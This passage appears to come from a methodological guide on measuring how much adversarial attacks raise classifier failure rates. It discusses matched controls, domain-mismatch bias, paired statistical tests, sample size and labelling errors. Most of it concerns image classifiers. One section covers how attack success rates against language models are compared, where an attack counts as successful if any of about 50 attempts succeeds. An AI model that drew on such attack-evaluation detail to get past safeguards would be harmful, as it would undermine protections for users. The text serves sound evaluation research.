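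A failure rate that rises steadily with the share of attacked digits is good evidence that those digits caused the failures. It doesn't show that optimisation was necessary, since training on digits with any strong pattern might also produce pictures that confuse the classifier. Training a model on digits with shuffled or flipped perturbations would test this. The wrong answers for each digit closely resembled those from the original attack, with correlations from 0.79 to 0.98, although the diffusion model never received the wrong labels. This is some indirect evidence that the optimised pattern matters. Beerens and colleagues report no human labelling, so some of the 93.6% may be pictures that people would also misread.

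The table compares these experiments with the prompt search by Jia and colleagues. It is a selection of attacks, not a complete survey.

| Source | What the attack changes | Control with the attack off | Failure rate on control | Failure rate on attack images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues (2018) | The generator's random input | Not reported | Unknown | 100%, by construction |
| Dai and colleagues (2023) | Each denoising step and the starting noise | Made, but used only for image quality | Unknown | 99.8% |
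| Beerens and colleagues (2024) | The generator's training images | Generator trained on clean digits | 0.5% | 93.6% |
| Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues (2025) | Each denoising step, with an on-off switch | Same generator and class names | 28% | 99.2% |
| Jia and colleagues (2026) | The wording of the prompt | None subtracted | Unknown | Above 84% |

### Searching inside the training distribution

Researchers with enough control over how images are made can search for mistakes without leaving the training distribution. Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, used a graphics program to render 3D objects from 11 categories without their usual colours and textures. Ten numbers describe the camera, including its position and direction, and eleven describe each light. The researchers sampled all of these numbers at random from fixed ranges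 and trained several classifiers on about half a million images.

New test pictures came from the same ranges, so they were not unusual for the classifier. The ordinary error rate c therefore equals the control rate k, and the whole difference between a and c comes from the search.

Madan and colleagues started each search from a picture the classifier got right. An evolutionary algorithm then tried nearby camera or light settings within the training ranges, using the results to choose the next ones. The table gives each classifier's error rate on random pictures and the share of correctly classified pictures from which the search found a mistake.

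| Classifier | Error on random pictures | Search success, camera | Search success, lighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-aliased network | 18% | 45% | 40% |
| Truly shift-invariant network | 20% | 53% | 25% |
| ResNet-18, pretrained | 24% | 58% | 36% |
| ResNet-18 | 25% | 71% | 42% |
| DeiT, distilled | 36% | 86% | 55% |
| DeiT | 37% | 85% | 51% |
| ViT | 42% | 85% | 65% |

The columns have different denominators, so 25% can't be subtracted directly from 71%. If ResNet-18 fails on 25% of random pictures and the camera search causes failures on 71% of the rest, the total failure rate is 25% + 0.75 × 71%, or about 78%, which is 53 points above the rate for random pictures.

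Comparing a search with single random pictures gives the search an advantage, because it can try many settings while each random picture gets one try. If every new view of an object had an independent 25% chance of causing a mistake, four random views would produce at least one mistake 68% of the time, and five would do so 76% of the time. Finding a mistake in 71% of cases is therefore unremarkable. Real views are not fully independent, since some objects are harder than others, but a few random tries would still find many mistakes.

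For ResNet-18, the successful camera searches changed the settings by an average of only 1.83% of their range. A matched control would start from the same correctly classified pictures and change the camera settings by the same amount in random directions, with the same number of tries. Its failure rate would show whether the search is better than random movement at finding mistakes, or whether mistakes are so common that almost any small movement finds one.

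Classifiers that made more errors on random pictures were generally also easier to attack by searching over camera settings. The two rates are almost perfectly correlated in the table, which suggests that the search exploits the same weakness that causes the ordinary errors. Madan and colleagues also plotted the camera settings that produced the ordinary errors and found no clear regions where they were concentrated.

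In a simpler experiment, however, the error rate on random examples was almost no guide to how often the search would find mistakes. Each example was a list of numbers, all between −10 and 10 for one class and between 20 and 40 for the other. Madan and colleagues attacked only classifiers with over 99% accuracy on random examples. The search still found a mistake near almost every correctly classified example, unless the training set was very large.

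For lists of 20 numbers, one classifier trained on 100,000 examples resisted the search. The search succeeded 8% of the time when the classifier was retrained on newly drawn examples, and 99% of the time when it was retrained from different random starting weights instead. All these classifiers had an error rate below 1% on random examples, so a test without a search could not have told them apart.

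Madan and colleagues also searched for small changes of viewpoint in ImageNet photographs, using a neural network to generate the new views. They excluded blurry results and acknowledge that the remaining images are only approximately within the training distribution. A control would need random changes of viewpoint generated by the same network and the same rule for excluding blurry images, because the network's flaws could also cause mistakes.

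### Why ImageNet-A is not a base rate

Although the photographs in ImageNet-A are unaltered, they cannot provide k because Hendrycks and colleagues selected them by searching for images that a classifier got wrong.

They showed ten crops of each photograph to two versions of ResNet-50 and deleted the photograph if either version classified any crop correctly or gave the correct class more than 15% confidence. They then limited repeats of the same confusion, such as a Persian cat labelled as a lynx, and finally chose clear photographs by hand.

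The first filter kept only pictures that ResNet-50 misclassified, so its error rate on them is 100% by construction. About 11% of the downloaded dragonfly pictures passed this filter. If the website's labels are right, ResNet-50's error rate on all the downloads is therefore at least about 11%. It could be considerably higher because the filter also removed many pictures that ResNet-50 would get wrong on an ordinary test with a single crop.

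The attack by Song and colleagues is similar. Their program draws new random numbers until it finds an image the classifier gets wrong, while Hendrycks and colleagues searched existing photographs until they had enough mistakes. The main difference is that the program also tries to turn each starting point into a mistake. In both cases, the failure rate of the classifier used for selection reflects the stopping rule.

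Failure rates for other classifiers are informative, but they aren't base rates either. DenseNet-121 fails on about 98% of ImageNet-A, while ordinary classifiers fail on at most about 10% of the usual ImageNet photographs of the same 200 classes. Some of that gap may come from the filter and some from the new image sources, which included a wildlife website and a photo-sharing site. Hendrycks and colleagues show that ImageNet-A differs greatly from ImageNet in its visual features, but this comparison doesn't separate the two causes.

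A suitable control for ImageNet-A would be a random sample of the downloaded photographs, taken before the filter was applied, with the same mix of classes and the same standard of clarity. The effect of selection would be a classifier's error rate on ImageNet-A minus its error rate on this sample.

A sample of the unfiltered photographs would also help when comparing classifiers. A ResNet-50 that Hendrycks and colleagues trained from scratch, and did not use in the filter, scored 2.2% on ImageNet-A. The larger ResNet-152 scored 6.1%, and DeiT-base, a vision transformer, scored 28.2%. They conclude that better designs are a promising way to make classifiers more robust. But DeiT-base may also score higher because its mistakes differ from those of the ResNet-50s used to filter the photographs. If it had only a small advantage on the unfiltered photographs, much of its lead on ImageNet-A would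 come from the choice of filter.

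## When controls come from a different domain

A team that can't make matched controls may use images from another domain, such as photographs as controls for adversarial drawings. Even if the photographs are all valid and correctly labelled, the classifier's error rate on them may be higher or lower than on drawings that nobody attacked. That difference becomes part of the excess failure rate and looks like an effect of the search.

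### The size of the bias

Let k′ be the failure rate on the substitute controls. Instead of a − k, the team measures a − k′, which has two parts:

a − k′ = (a − k) + (k − k′).

The first part is the true excess. The second is the bias, which is the difference in error rate between unattacked images from the two domains. In the invented example, a is 52% and k is 38%, so the true excess is 14 points. The table shows what the team would report with three substitutes.

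| Substitute controls | Error rate (k′) | Bias | Apparent excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier than the matched controls | 15% | +23 points | 37 points |
| Harder | 52% | −14 points | 0 points |
| Harder still | 60% | −22 points | −8 points |

The easy controls more than double the apparent effect of the search. With the hardest controls, the search seems to have made the images easier to classify.

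The bias doesn't depend on the attack. If the attack did nothing, a and k would both be 38%, and the team would still report a 23-point excess over the easy controls.

The bias depends on the classifier, because k and k′ are both its error rates. Using the same substitute controls for two classifiers therefore doesn't make the comparison between them fair.

### When both sets mix the same domains

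Having both domains in both sets is not enough if the proportions differ. Suppose the classifier has these failure rates:

| Domain | Attacked | Unattacked | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawings | 52% | 38% | 14 points |
| Photographs | 35% | 10% | 25 points |

If drawings make up 80% of the adversarial images but only 20% of the controls, the pooled failure rates are

attacked: 0.8 × 52% + 0.2 × 35% = 48.6%

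unattacked: 0.2 × 38% + 0.8 × 10% = 15.6%.

The pooled gap is 33 points, which is larger than the excess in either domain. If the controls had also been 80% drawings, their failure rate would have been 32.4% and the excess 16.2 points. The other 16.8 points are bias, equal to the 60-point difference in the share of drawings multiplied by the 28-point difference in failure rate between unattacked drawings and photographs.

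Pooling can also reverse the result, an effect called Simpson's paradox. If drawings were 5% of the adversarial images and 95% of the controls, the pooled failure rates would be 35.9% for the adversarial images and 36.6% for the controls. The attack would seem to reduce failures slightly, although it increases them in both domains.

### Why ready-made benchmarks are poor controls

Benchmarks of unusual images are convenient controls because they are already collected and labelled, but the images in a benchmark of one style usually differ from other images in more than style. ImageNet-R, for example, contains artistic renditions of ImageNet objects, and Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) point out in *CNS-Bench* that these also show large changes in shape and perspective. If an attack turned ordinary photographs into drawings but kept each object's outline, drawings from ImageNet-R could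 be harder to classify than matched controls because of these other changes.

Dünkel and colleagues tried to isolate such changes by generating images with Stable Diffusion. They made images of 100 ImageNet classes and applied 14 changes of style or weather at increasing strengths. Each changed image has an unchanged version generated from the same random starting point. To keep the objects' shapes similar, they applied the change only during the last 75% of the generation steps.

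The researchers compared their generated pictures with OOD-CV, a collection of real photographs sorted by what makes them unusual. A ResNet-50 trained on ordinary OOD-CV images did better on the generated weather scenes than on the real ones. The researchers suspect that the real photographs were harder partly because of their quality, size and noise. A team that used real snow photographs as controls for clean, high-resolution snow scenes could therefore overestimate the control error rate and underestimate the excess failures.

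The difference between domains also varies by classifier. A ResNet-50's error rate, averaged over the 14 changes, rose from 9% on unchanged pictures to 28% at the greatest strength. For one version of CLIP, it rose from 13% to 19%. If a team attacked the strongly changed pictures and used the unchanged ones as controls, the bias would be about 19 percentage points for ResNet-50 and 6 for CLIP. ResNet-50 would seem much more vulnerable to the attack even if the true excess were the same for both.

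Class difficulty can be just as misleading. Dünkel and colleagues report that a ResNet-50 was wrong on about 20% of ordinary ImageNet photographs and 9% of unchanged generated pictures. The gap doesn't mean that generated pictures are easier in general, because the 100 classes include distinctive things such as ostriches, school buses and volcanoes, and the researchers had filtered out pictures that didn't show the right object. With the ImageNet photographs as the baseline, the strongest changes would seem to add only 8 points of error instead of 19.

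The list of classes can also make one style harder than another. Many classifiers began to fail suddenly once the cartoon style reached a certain strength, possibly because "comic book" is an ImageNet class, so a classifier may name the style instead of the animal or object in the picture. If so, pencil sketches would be a poor control for adversarial cartoons, even if people could recognise the objects equally well in both.

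Filters that remove invalid pictures can create a further mismatch. Dünkel and colleagues tested a common filter that uses CLIP to check whether a picture matches its class name. It removed 90% of the pictures that didn't show their class, but also 36% of those that did. The valid pictures it removed tended to be hard ones. The researchers' own filter, which also compared each changed picture with its unchanged version, removed 88% of the invalid pictures and only 12% of the valid ones.

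In the invented example, suppose a filter removed 36 of every 100 valid controls, including 24 of the 38 that the classifier got wrong. The remaining 64 controls would include 14 failures, so k would fall from 38% to 22%. If the adversarial images didn't go through the same filter, the excess would rise from 14 points to 30.

### Real photographs and generated pictures

Real photographs are a common baseline for generated adversarial images. Research on telling the two apart suggests that a mismatch remains even when researchers choose photographs that show the same things as the generated images.

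Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026), in *When Does Training on synthetic data provably work?*, started with 10,400 ImageNet photographs of four kinds of big cat and four kinds of bear. One model described each photograph, and four modern image generators turned the descriptions into 32,200 new pictures. A network trained to separate the photographs from the generated pictures did so almost perfectly, though many of the generated ones looked real to people.

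When two sets are this easy to separate, the 2q − 1 limit barely constrains the difference between their error rates. At q = 99%, the limit is 98 percentage points. Odunlami and colleagues produced a gap of about this size by training classifiers on correctly labelled generated pictures and wrongly labelled photographs. One classifier was wrong on about 0.5% of generated pictures and 99.25% of photographs.

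The researchers acknowledge that ordinary training would almost never produce such a classifier. They also trained 90 network designs only on correctly labelled generated pictures. The networks that made more errors on new generated pictures generally made more on photographs too, and for one generator the error rate on generated pictures accounted for 92% of the variation in the error rate on photographs.

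Generated pictures may therefore be useful for ranking classifiers. But a correlation doesn't show how large the bias is, which depends on the difference between the two error rates. If every network's error rate were 20 points higher on photographs, the correlation would be perfect and the bias would still be 20 points.

In *Synthetic Image Detection with CLIP*, Willi, Mathys and Graber (2026) also paired photographs with pictures generated from descriptions of them, which provides some evidence about how images with the same content can differ. Measures of quality, noisiness and sharpness overlapped only partly between the real and generated images in their collections. Their detectors tended to rate cleaner, more polished and more carefully composed images as more likely to be generated. A description can specify a bear by a river, but it usually leaves out the camera shake and poor light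 in the original photograph, which could affect a classifier's error rate.

Plain pictures from another generator are not a safe substitute either. Willi and colleagues measured detectors by mean average precision, for which 1 is perfect. Detectors trained on newer generators scored 0.92 on pictures from those generators but 0.42 on an older collection, whose generated images came mostly from a different type of generator. About half the images in that collection are real, so guessing would score around 0.5. The features that distinguished the newer generators' pictures from photographs did not help detect the older ones.

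### Digits compared with noise, clothes and photographs

Changing the domain of the controls can reverse a published comparison. *Detecting Adversarial Examples and Other Misclassifications in Neural Networks by Introspection* tested whether a network's confidence can be used to detect its mistakes. One network classified handwritten digits and another classified CIFAR-10 photographs. Each received attacked images, random noise and images from other collections.

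The table gives the chance, in percent, that the network was more confident about an ordinary test image than about an image of the listed type. At 50, confidence does not help tell the two apart. Below 50, the network was usually more confident about the listed type.

| Images | Digit network | CIFAR-10 network |
|---|---|---|
| Attack with repeated gradient steps | 76.0 | 14.4 |
| Attack with a single gradient step | 85.6 | 89.5 |
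| DeepFool, which seeks the smallest change that causes a mistake | 98.1 | 95.0 |
| Patched images that the network got wrong | 86.3 | 67.6 |
| Gaussian noise | 24.1 | 96.1 |
| Uniform noise | 21.2 | 85.6 |
| Pictures of clothing | 93.7 | 92.4 |
| The other network's collection | 98.4 | 92.6 |

For the digit network, images from the repeated-step attack were much easier to flag than Gaussian noise (76.0 against 24.1) but much harder than CIFAR-10 photographs (98.4). A researcher could use the first comparison to argue that adversarial images are easier to detect than other unusual images, and the second to argue the opposite. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the attack, because noise and photographs differ from digits in almost every way.

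For the CIFAR-10 network, the choice of control affects the result much less. The repeated-step attack scored 14.4, far below every other type of image in the table, so its mistakes were unusually confident whichever control is used.

The patched images are the closest match in domain, since they are ordinary digits or photographs with a black square added. The set includes only images the network got wrong, so it can't provide k, but it does suit the question of whether adversarial mistakes are more confident than other mistakes. For the digit network, the answer depends on the attack. Mistakes from repeated steps were harder to flag than mistakes from patches, those from a single step were about as hard, and those from DeepFool were easier.

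The researchers also trained a new detector on examples of every type in the table. For the digit network, it scored between 99.8 and 100 on noise, clothing and photographs, but 87.8 on patched digits. On the patched CIFAR-10 images, it scored 69.8. The detector did worst when the mistakes were on the same kind of image as the correct answers, so much of its success may have come from recognising unfamiliar domains.

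### Attacks that start from unusual images

In *Better the Devil you Know*, Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues (2019) kept the attack the same and changed the domain of the starting images. They attacked a CIFAR-10 network trained on adversarial images, and an attack succeeded if the network predicted the class the attacker had chosen. In one version, the attacker chose a random class other than the network's original prediction. In the other, the attacker chose the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability.

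| Starting images | Average confidence before attack | Success, random target | Success, least likely target |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 93% | 22.9% | 5.1% |
| ImageNet photographs | 74% | 44.9% | 4.9% |
| VOC12 photographs | 75% | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Photographs from the internet | 74% | 46.3% | 12.2% |
| Handwritten digits | 81% | 5.1% | 0.0% |
| Gaussian noise | 52% | 87.9% | 7.1% |

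With random targets, the attack succeeded 87.9% of the time on noise and 22.9% of the time on CIFAR-10 photographs. The target was never the network's original answer, so the success rate before the attack was zero for every type of image. The untouched images therefore serve as a control within each domain, and the difference can't come from noise images that already had the target label.

The difference between noise and photographs could still come from how easily any change alters the network's answer. Before the attack, the network was much less confident about noise than about photographs, so random changes of the same size might also have moved more noise images than photographs into the target class. Sehwag and colleagues would have needed to test random changes in each domain to measure how much the attack's search added.

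The advantage of starting from noise nearly disappears when the target is the least likely class. If the random targets were spread evenly over the nine available classes, these figures imply that the attack reached the other eight about 98% of the time from noise and 25% of the time from CIFAR-10 photographs, so the fourfold advantage applies to most target classes.

Sehwag and colleagues also attacked an ImageNet network that had a different defence, using random targets, and there noise was the hardest starting point. The attack succeeded 48.5% of the time from noise and at least 98.8% of the time from every other collection, including handwritten digits. How easy a domain is to attack depends on the network, so a team can't measure the bias on one network and use it to correct the results for another.

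The experiment shows that resistance to attacks on familiar photographs may not extend to other images, which matters for security if attackers can submit any image. The experiment doesn't measure an excess failure rate, because the starting images from other collections have no correct label among the ten classes.

### The choice of source photographs

Even photographs from a single collection can differ enough to affect the result. Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2021), in *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks*, took the 19,025 ImageNet validation photographs that seven classifiers all labelled correctly. They attacked each photograph using one classifier and tested whether the altered photograph fooled the others. They also altered the photographs without an attack, by adding two kinds of random noise and changing the contrast, under the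 same limit on how much any colour value could change.

These ordinary alterations changed at least one classifier's answer on 9,615 photographs, which the researchers called fragile. The table shows how often attacks made with ResNet-50 fooled four other classifiers. The difference column is calculated from the researchers' figures.

| Classifier tested | Attack | Gaussian noise | Difference | Attack, fragile photographs | Attack, other photographs |
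|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SqueezeNet | 43% | 36% | 7 points | 71% | 17% |
| VGG-16 | 32% | 11% | 21 points | 51% | 15% |
| DenseNet-121 | 28% | 6% | 22 points | 44% | 14% |
| ViT-B, a vision transformer | 4% | 3% | 1 point | 7% | 0% |

The same attack on VGG-16 succeeded on 51% of the fragile photographs and 15% of the others. A team that attacked one group and took its controls from the other could therefore introduce a large bias even if all the images came from ImageNet.

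The noise column also changes which classifier looks most vulnerable. The attack fooled SqueezeNet most often, but Gaussian noise fooled it nearly as often, so most of those failures needed no search. VGG-16 and DenseNet-121 failed less often under attack, but the search appears to account for a much larger share of their failures. This comparison is approximate because the attack could take 50 steps and try up to five target classes, and the noise may have had fewer tries.

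The researchers identified the fragile photographs from the classifiers' mistakes on altered images, so the noise failure rate on the remaining photographs is zero by construction. A fair control rate for either group would require fresh noise that was not used to sort the photographs.

Ozbulak and colleagues also drew 10,000 random samples of 1,000 photographs each. For some pairs of classifiers, the highest and lowest success rates differed by as much as 12.5 points. When the success rate is near 50%, chance alone would produce a gap of about 12 points between the two most extreme of 10,000 draws, while a typical draw would be within about 3 points of the average. The researchers take the gap as a sign that random draws can give conflicting results. The difference between fragile and other photographs is much stronger evidence that the choice of source matters.

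### Correcting for the mismatch

The best remedy is to run both the attack and its control in every domain. The team would need four sets of images: attacked and unattacked drawings, and attacked and unattacked photographs. It could then report an excess of 14 points for drawings and 25 for photographs.

A team can also report a single combined figure if it states the weights. The average excess is 16.2 points if 80% of the images are drawings and 19.5 points if half are, and each figure is correct for its mix. The team should choose the mix to suit the question, for example by matching the kinds of image the classifier will process in use, and not by which images were easiest to collect.

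Measured within each domain, the excess is 11 points larger for photographs than for drawings, but photographs also had more correct answers to lose. The attack caused a net loss of 23% of the correct answers on drawings and 28% on photographs, so its effect on the two domains is more similar than the difference in points suggests.

If the existing controls have the wrong mix, the team can reweight them. In the pooled example, giving drawings 80% of the weight raises the control rate from 15.6% to 32.4% and removes the bias. Reweighting works here because 20% of the controls were drawings. If none were, reweighting could not show how often the classifier fails on unattacked drawings.

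When the images don't fall into a few clear groups, a team can train a classifier to tell the attack's source images from the controls. If it trains on equal numbers of each and gives a control image x a probability p(x) of being an attack source, the weight for that control is

w(x) = p(x) / (1 − p(x)).

Controls that look more like the attack's source images then get more weight. The team has to compare them with the sources as they were before the attack. Comparing them with the attacked images would favour controls that resemble the effects of the search, which could remove part of the excess the team wants to measure.

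This method also needs overlap between the controls and the attack's sources, as Odunlami and colleagues note in their review of earlier work. Suppose 990 of 1,000 controls look nothing like the attack's sources and get a weight of 0.01, while the other 10 get a weight of 99. The weighted error rate would depend almost entirely on those 10. Since networks can separate photographs from generated pictures almost perfectly, photographs will rarely provide enough overlap to replace generated controls.

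For generated images, reweighting is usually unnecessary as well, because the pictures needed to calculate the weights are themselves the matched controls.

### Bracketing the answer

When matched controls are impossible, the team can use several substitute sets and report the range of results. If it knows that one set is easier than matched controls would be and another is harder, the true excess must lie between the two results. Suppose the model fails on 52% of the images from the search. Control rates of 15% and 60% give a range of −8 to 37 points, so the team can't tell whether the search increased failures. Rates of 30% and 45% give a range of 7 to 22 points, which shows that it did.

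The range is valid only if the matched rate lies between the substitutes' rates, and two different rates don't guarantee that. Photographs and neat pencil sketches might both be easier than the messy drawings used in the attack. Adding a third easy set wouldn't fix this, even if all three gave similar results.

The team can also calculate how large a domain difference would explain the whole gap. If the classifier fails on 52% of adversarial drawings and 15% of substitute photographs, its failure rate on unattacked drawings would have to be 37 percentage points higher than on the photographs. Whether this is plausible depends on the images and the classifier. The strongest changes in CNS-Bench added about 19 points of error for ResNet-50, but covering parts of the object in LAION-C added about 75 points for a large modern model. A 37-point gap alone therefore doesn't rule out the domain difference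 as the explanation.

### The case for varied controls

Some researchers may prefer varied controls because they don't match the attack. Attackers can choose many kinds of image, and a result based on one narrow kind may not apply to others. A matched set of drawings, however carefully the team builds it, doesn't measure how a model performs on photographs.

Using images from several domains helps test how widely a result applies. Sehwag and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to put images from outside its ten classes into an extra "background" class. After training with 5,000 ImageNet images, the success rate of attacks that started from ImageNet images fell from 44.9% to 7.4%. They also found that training on one collection of images could improve resistance to attacks that started from others. Each comparison still used the same kind of starting image before and after the extra training,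 so a change of domain could not explain the improvement.

A mixed control set doesn't have this protection when the attack uses only one domain. Suppose a team attacks drawings and gets a failure rate of 52%. Its controls come equally from five domains, with error rates of 10%, 20%, 38%, 52% and 70%. The average is 38%, so the apparent excess is 14 points. If the team replaces the hardest domain with another that has an error rate of 20%, the average falls to 28% and the apparent excess rises to 24 points, even though the attack and the adversarial images are the same.

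The team can get both variety and a fair comparison by attacking images from all five domains and matching controls to each attack. If the excess is positive in all five, the search causes failures across a wide range of images. If it is positive only for drawings, an average over the five domains could hide that.

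## Testing the difference: sample size, number of attempts and labelling errors

Even with well-matched controls, the excess failure rate is an estimate from a limited number of images. Suppose the team in the invented example tested 500 pairs, each with an adversarial image and a control from the same source, and got these results:

| | Control fails | Control correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
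| Adversarial image fails | 140 | 120 | 260 (52%) |
| Adversarial image correct | 50 | 190 | 240 (48%) |
| Total | 190 (38%) | 310 (62%) | 500 |

The 14-point excess could be partly due to chance. It could also be too large if the attack had more attempts than the controls, or if labellers made more mistakes on one set than on the other.

### Pairs that disagree

The 140 pairs in which both images fail add equally to both failure rates, and the 190 in which neither fails add to neither. The excess therefore comes entirely from the other 170 pairs:

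(120 − 50) / 500 = 14 percentage points.

If optimisation made no difference, each of those 170 pairs would be equally likely to go either way, and about 85 would go each way. McNemar's test, from 1947, measures how far the results are from an even split. If b is the number of pairs in which only the adversarial image fails and c is the number in which only the control fails, then

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = 70² / 170 = 28.8.

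Without a real difference, this statistic would exceed 3.84 about 5% of the time and reach 28.8 about once in ten million tests.

As *Visible Reasoning Is Not a Universal Optimizer* (2026) notes, pairs with matching results provide no evidence of a difference. They do affect its size, though. If the same 170 disagreements had come from 5,000 pairs, the statistic would still be 28.8, but the excess would be only 1.4 points. The team should therefore also calculate a confidence interval. With n pairs, the standard error is

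√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(170 − 9.8) / 500 = 2.5 points.

The approximate 95% interval is 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, or 9 to 19 points.

If the team treated the images as two separate groups, the interval would be 8 to 20 points, and the team would need about 757 images in each group to match the precision of the 500 pairs. Pairing helps because a source that gives a hard control also tends to give a hard adversarial image. Miller (2024) shows in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that pairing reduces the variance of the difference by twice the covariance between the two results, which is a reduction of 34% here.

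In 50 pairs the classifier got only the adversarial version right, so monotonicity doesn't hold here. The attack caused errors on 120 of the 310 images the classifier would otherwise have got right, which is 39% rather than the 23% calculated from the failure rates alone.

The choice between versions of McNemar's test hardly matters with 170 disagreements, but it can matter when few pairs disagree. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) gives a medical example in which 8 of 21 children changed status after a transplant, 7 of them in the same direction. The ordinary test gives p = 0.034, but an exact version gives p = 0.070. The paper also compares several versions in 9,595 scenarios without a real difference, using a 5% significance level. The exact test gave a false alarm only 2.0% of the time on average, which means it is also more likely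 to miss real differences. The ordinary test averaged 4.3% and never exceeded 5.4%, while a compromise called the mid-p test averaged 3.5% and stayed below 5%. The paper recommends the mid-p test, or the ordinary one if small violations of the 5% level are acceptable.

### Several images from one source

McNemar's test assumes that the pairs are independent, which is often untrue when a team makes several adversarial images from each photograph or prompt. Suppose the 500 pairs came from only 100 photographs, and all five pairs from a photograph always gave the same result. The team would then have only 100 independent results, with 24 photographs on which only the adversarial images failed and 10 on which only the controls failed. The excess would still be 14 points, but χ² would fall to 14² / 34 = 5.8 and the interval would widen to 3 to 25 points.

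Real images from a shared source usually agree less than this. *Reliability of Family Proxy Data for Studies of Malignant Mesothelioma*, a medical study in which each patient and relative answered several questions, uses an adjusted test by Durkalski and colleagues. If source k has nₖ pairs, of which only the adversarial image fails in bₖ and only the control in cₖ, the statistic is

χ² = [Σ (bₖ − cₖ)/nₖ]² / Σ [(bₖ − cₖ)/nₖ]².

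With one pair per source, this is McNemar's test. With five identical pairs per source, it gives 5.8, as above.

The team can calculate the interval by drawing 100 sources at random with replacement, keeping all the pairs from each, and recalculating the excess. After repeating this several thousand times, it takes the middle 95% of the results. *Visible Reasoning Is Not a Universal Optimizer* does this with 304 questions put to language models under many conditions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) also resamples whole questions instead of treating each paraphrase as independent.

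On three language tests with related questions, Miller found that the correction multiplied the standard error of a model's score by 1.1, 1.9 and 3.05. The largest increase was on a test with many questions about the same passage.

Test images can share a patch as well as a source photograph. If a team trains one patch and places it on 500 photographs, the interval describes how well that patch would work on similar photographs. To learn how well the method produces patches, the team would have to train several independently and resample by patch, keeping each patch's images together. The interval also doesn't cover other classifiers, even ones with the same design, because retraining from different starting weights can change the result, as Madan and colleagues found.

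### How many pairs to test

The number of pairs depends on the smallest excess the team wants to detect and on how often the two images in a pair give different results. Let δ be the true excess and d the share of pairs that disagree. For an 80% chance of detecting the excess at the 5% significance level, the team needs about

n = (1.96√d + 0.84√(d − δ²))² / δ²

independent pairs. *Performance of Malnutrition Universal Screening Tool and Patient-Generated Subjective Global Assessment*, a study of cancer patients in Nairobi, uses this formula to plan a comparison of two screening tools. The table gives the result for several values.

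| True excess | 20% of pairs disagree | 34% disagree | 50% disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 points | 78 | 134 | 198 |
| 10 points | 155 | 265 | 391 |
| 5 points | 626 | 1,066 | 1,568 |
| 2 points | 3,923 | 6,670 | 9,809 |

The 500 pairs in the example are more than enough to detect an excess of 14 points, but a test of that size would often miss an excess of 5 points. Halving the excess roughly quadruples the number of pairs needed.

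The team won't know d in advance, but d can't be smaller than the excess. *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study* gives an upper limit, which is the value of d if the two results in a pair are unrelated, here a + k − 2ak. For failure rates of 52% and 38%, d is therefore between 14% and 50%, and the team would need between 54 and 200 pairs. It could plan for 200, or estimate d from a first batch. Someone can count the pairs that disagree without knowing which image in each pair is adversarial, so the estimate need not reveal the excess.

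If an attack involves chance, the team could also run it several times on each source, though adding sources is usually more efficient. In an example by Miller, asking a model each question twice reduces the variance of its score by a third, while asking twice as many questions reduces it by half. Even unlimited repeats would reduce the variance by only two-thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

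### The number of attempts

An attack that gets many attempts has an advantage even if its optimisation does nothing. If an unoptimised draw fails 5% of the time, the chance that at least one of 50 independent draws fails is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%.

A team that gave the attack 50 attempts and the control only one would report an excess of 87 percentage points even if the attack had no effect.

The controls therefore need 50 attempts too. If the team counts an attack as successful when any of its 50 images causes a mistake, it should count the control for that source as a failure when any of its 50 draws causes one. The draws remain unoptimised because the team scores all of them instead of selecting only the failures as controls. Each source still provides only one pair of results, so 500 sources with 50 attempts each give 500 pairs, not 25,000.

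An attempt is any image the attack could have submitted as a success. If a program checks the classifier's answer after each of 50 steps and stops at the first mistake, it makes up to 50 attempts, even though it returns only one image.

The team can't calculate the rate for 50 draws from the average rate for one, because sources differ in difficulty. Each of these cases has an average failure rate of 5% per draw:

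| How failures are spread over the sources | At least one failure in 50 draws |
|---|---|
| Every source fails 5% of the time | 92% |
| Half the sources fail 10% of the time, the rest never | 50% |
| One source in 20 always fails, the rest never | 5% |

Chouldechova and colleagues saw the same effect in language models. They sent each unmodified request to a model 49 times, under settings that made its responses more or less random. For one model, the average success rate for a single response stayed at about 20% under most settings. But as the responses became more random, the share of requests with at least one success rose, because more requests went from almost no chance of success to a small one.

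Chouldechova and colleagues also re-examined a published comparison of attacks, in which an attack counted as successful if at least one of about 50 attempts worked, but each unmodified request got only one attempt. For one model, the reported success rates were 0.88 for the best attack and 0.31 for the unmodified requests. When they sampled 50 responses to each unmodified request, the success rate for those requests rose to 0.83, which reduced the gap from 57 percentage points to about 5.

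The 5-point gap is approximate because the researchers used a different automated judge to decide which responses counted as successes. They expect the two judges to agree in most cases, but even a small disagreement could be larger than the gap. They also used a setting that makes responses unusually varied, so the extra attempts may not account for the whole rise from 0.31 to 0.83. Still, most of the other attacks in the original comparison scored below 0.6 on this model, so repeating a request unchanged would be a difficult baseline for them to beat.

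When the controls already fail often, the failure rate under attack can't be much higher than theirs after many attempts. With a control rate of 38% per draw, ten independent draws would include at least one failure 99% of the time. A team can avoid this problem by reporting the attack and control failure rates after 1, 5, 10 and 50 attempts. An attack that causes a mistake much sooner than random draws is still useful to an attacker, even if both eventually succeed on nearly every source.

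### When the labels are wrong

The classifier's answer counts as a failure if it differs from the label the team gave the image, so a wrong label can create a failure or hide one. Let t be the true failure rate. The sensitivity, S, is the share of true failures that the team records as failures. The false-positive rate, F, is the share of correct answers that it records as failures by mistake. The observed rate, r, then has two parts:

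r = S·t + F·(1 − t).

Suppose the true failure rate is 38% in both sets, so the attack has no effect, and that sensitivity is 95% in both. If the false-positive rate is 5% for the controls and 20% for the adversarial images, the observed rates are

controls: 0.95 × 38% + 0.05 × 62% = 39.2%

adversarial images: 0.95 × 38% + 0.20 × 62% = 48.5%.

The team would report a 9.3-point excess caused entirely by labelling errors. The false-positive rate could plausibly be higher for adversarial images, because an attack can change what an image shows while the team keeps the old label.

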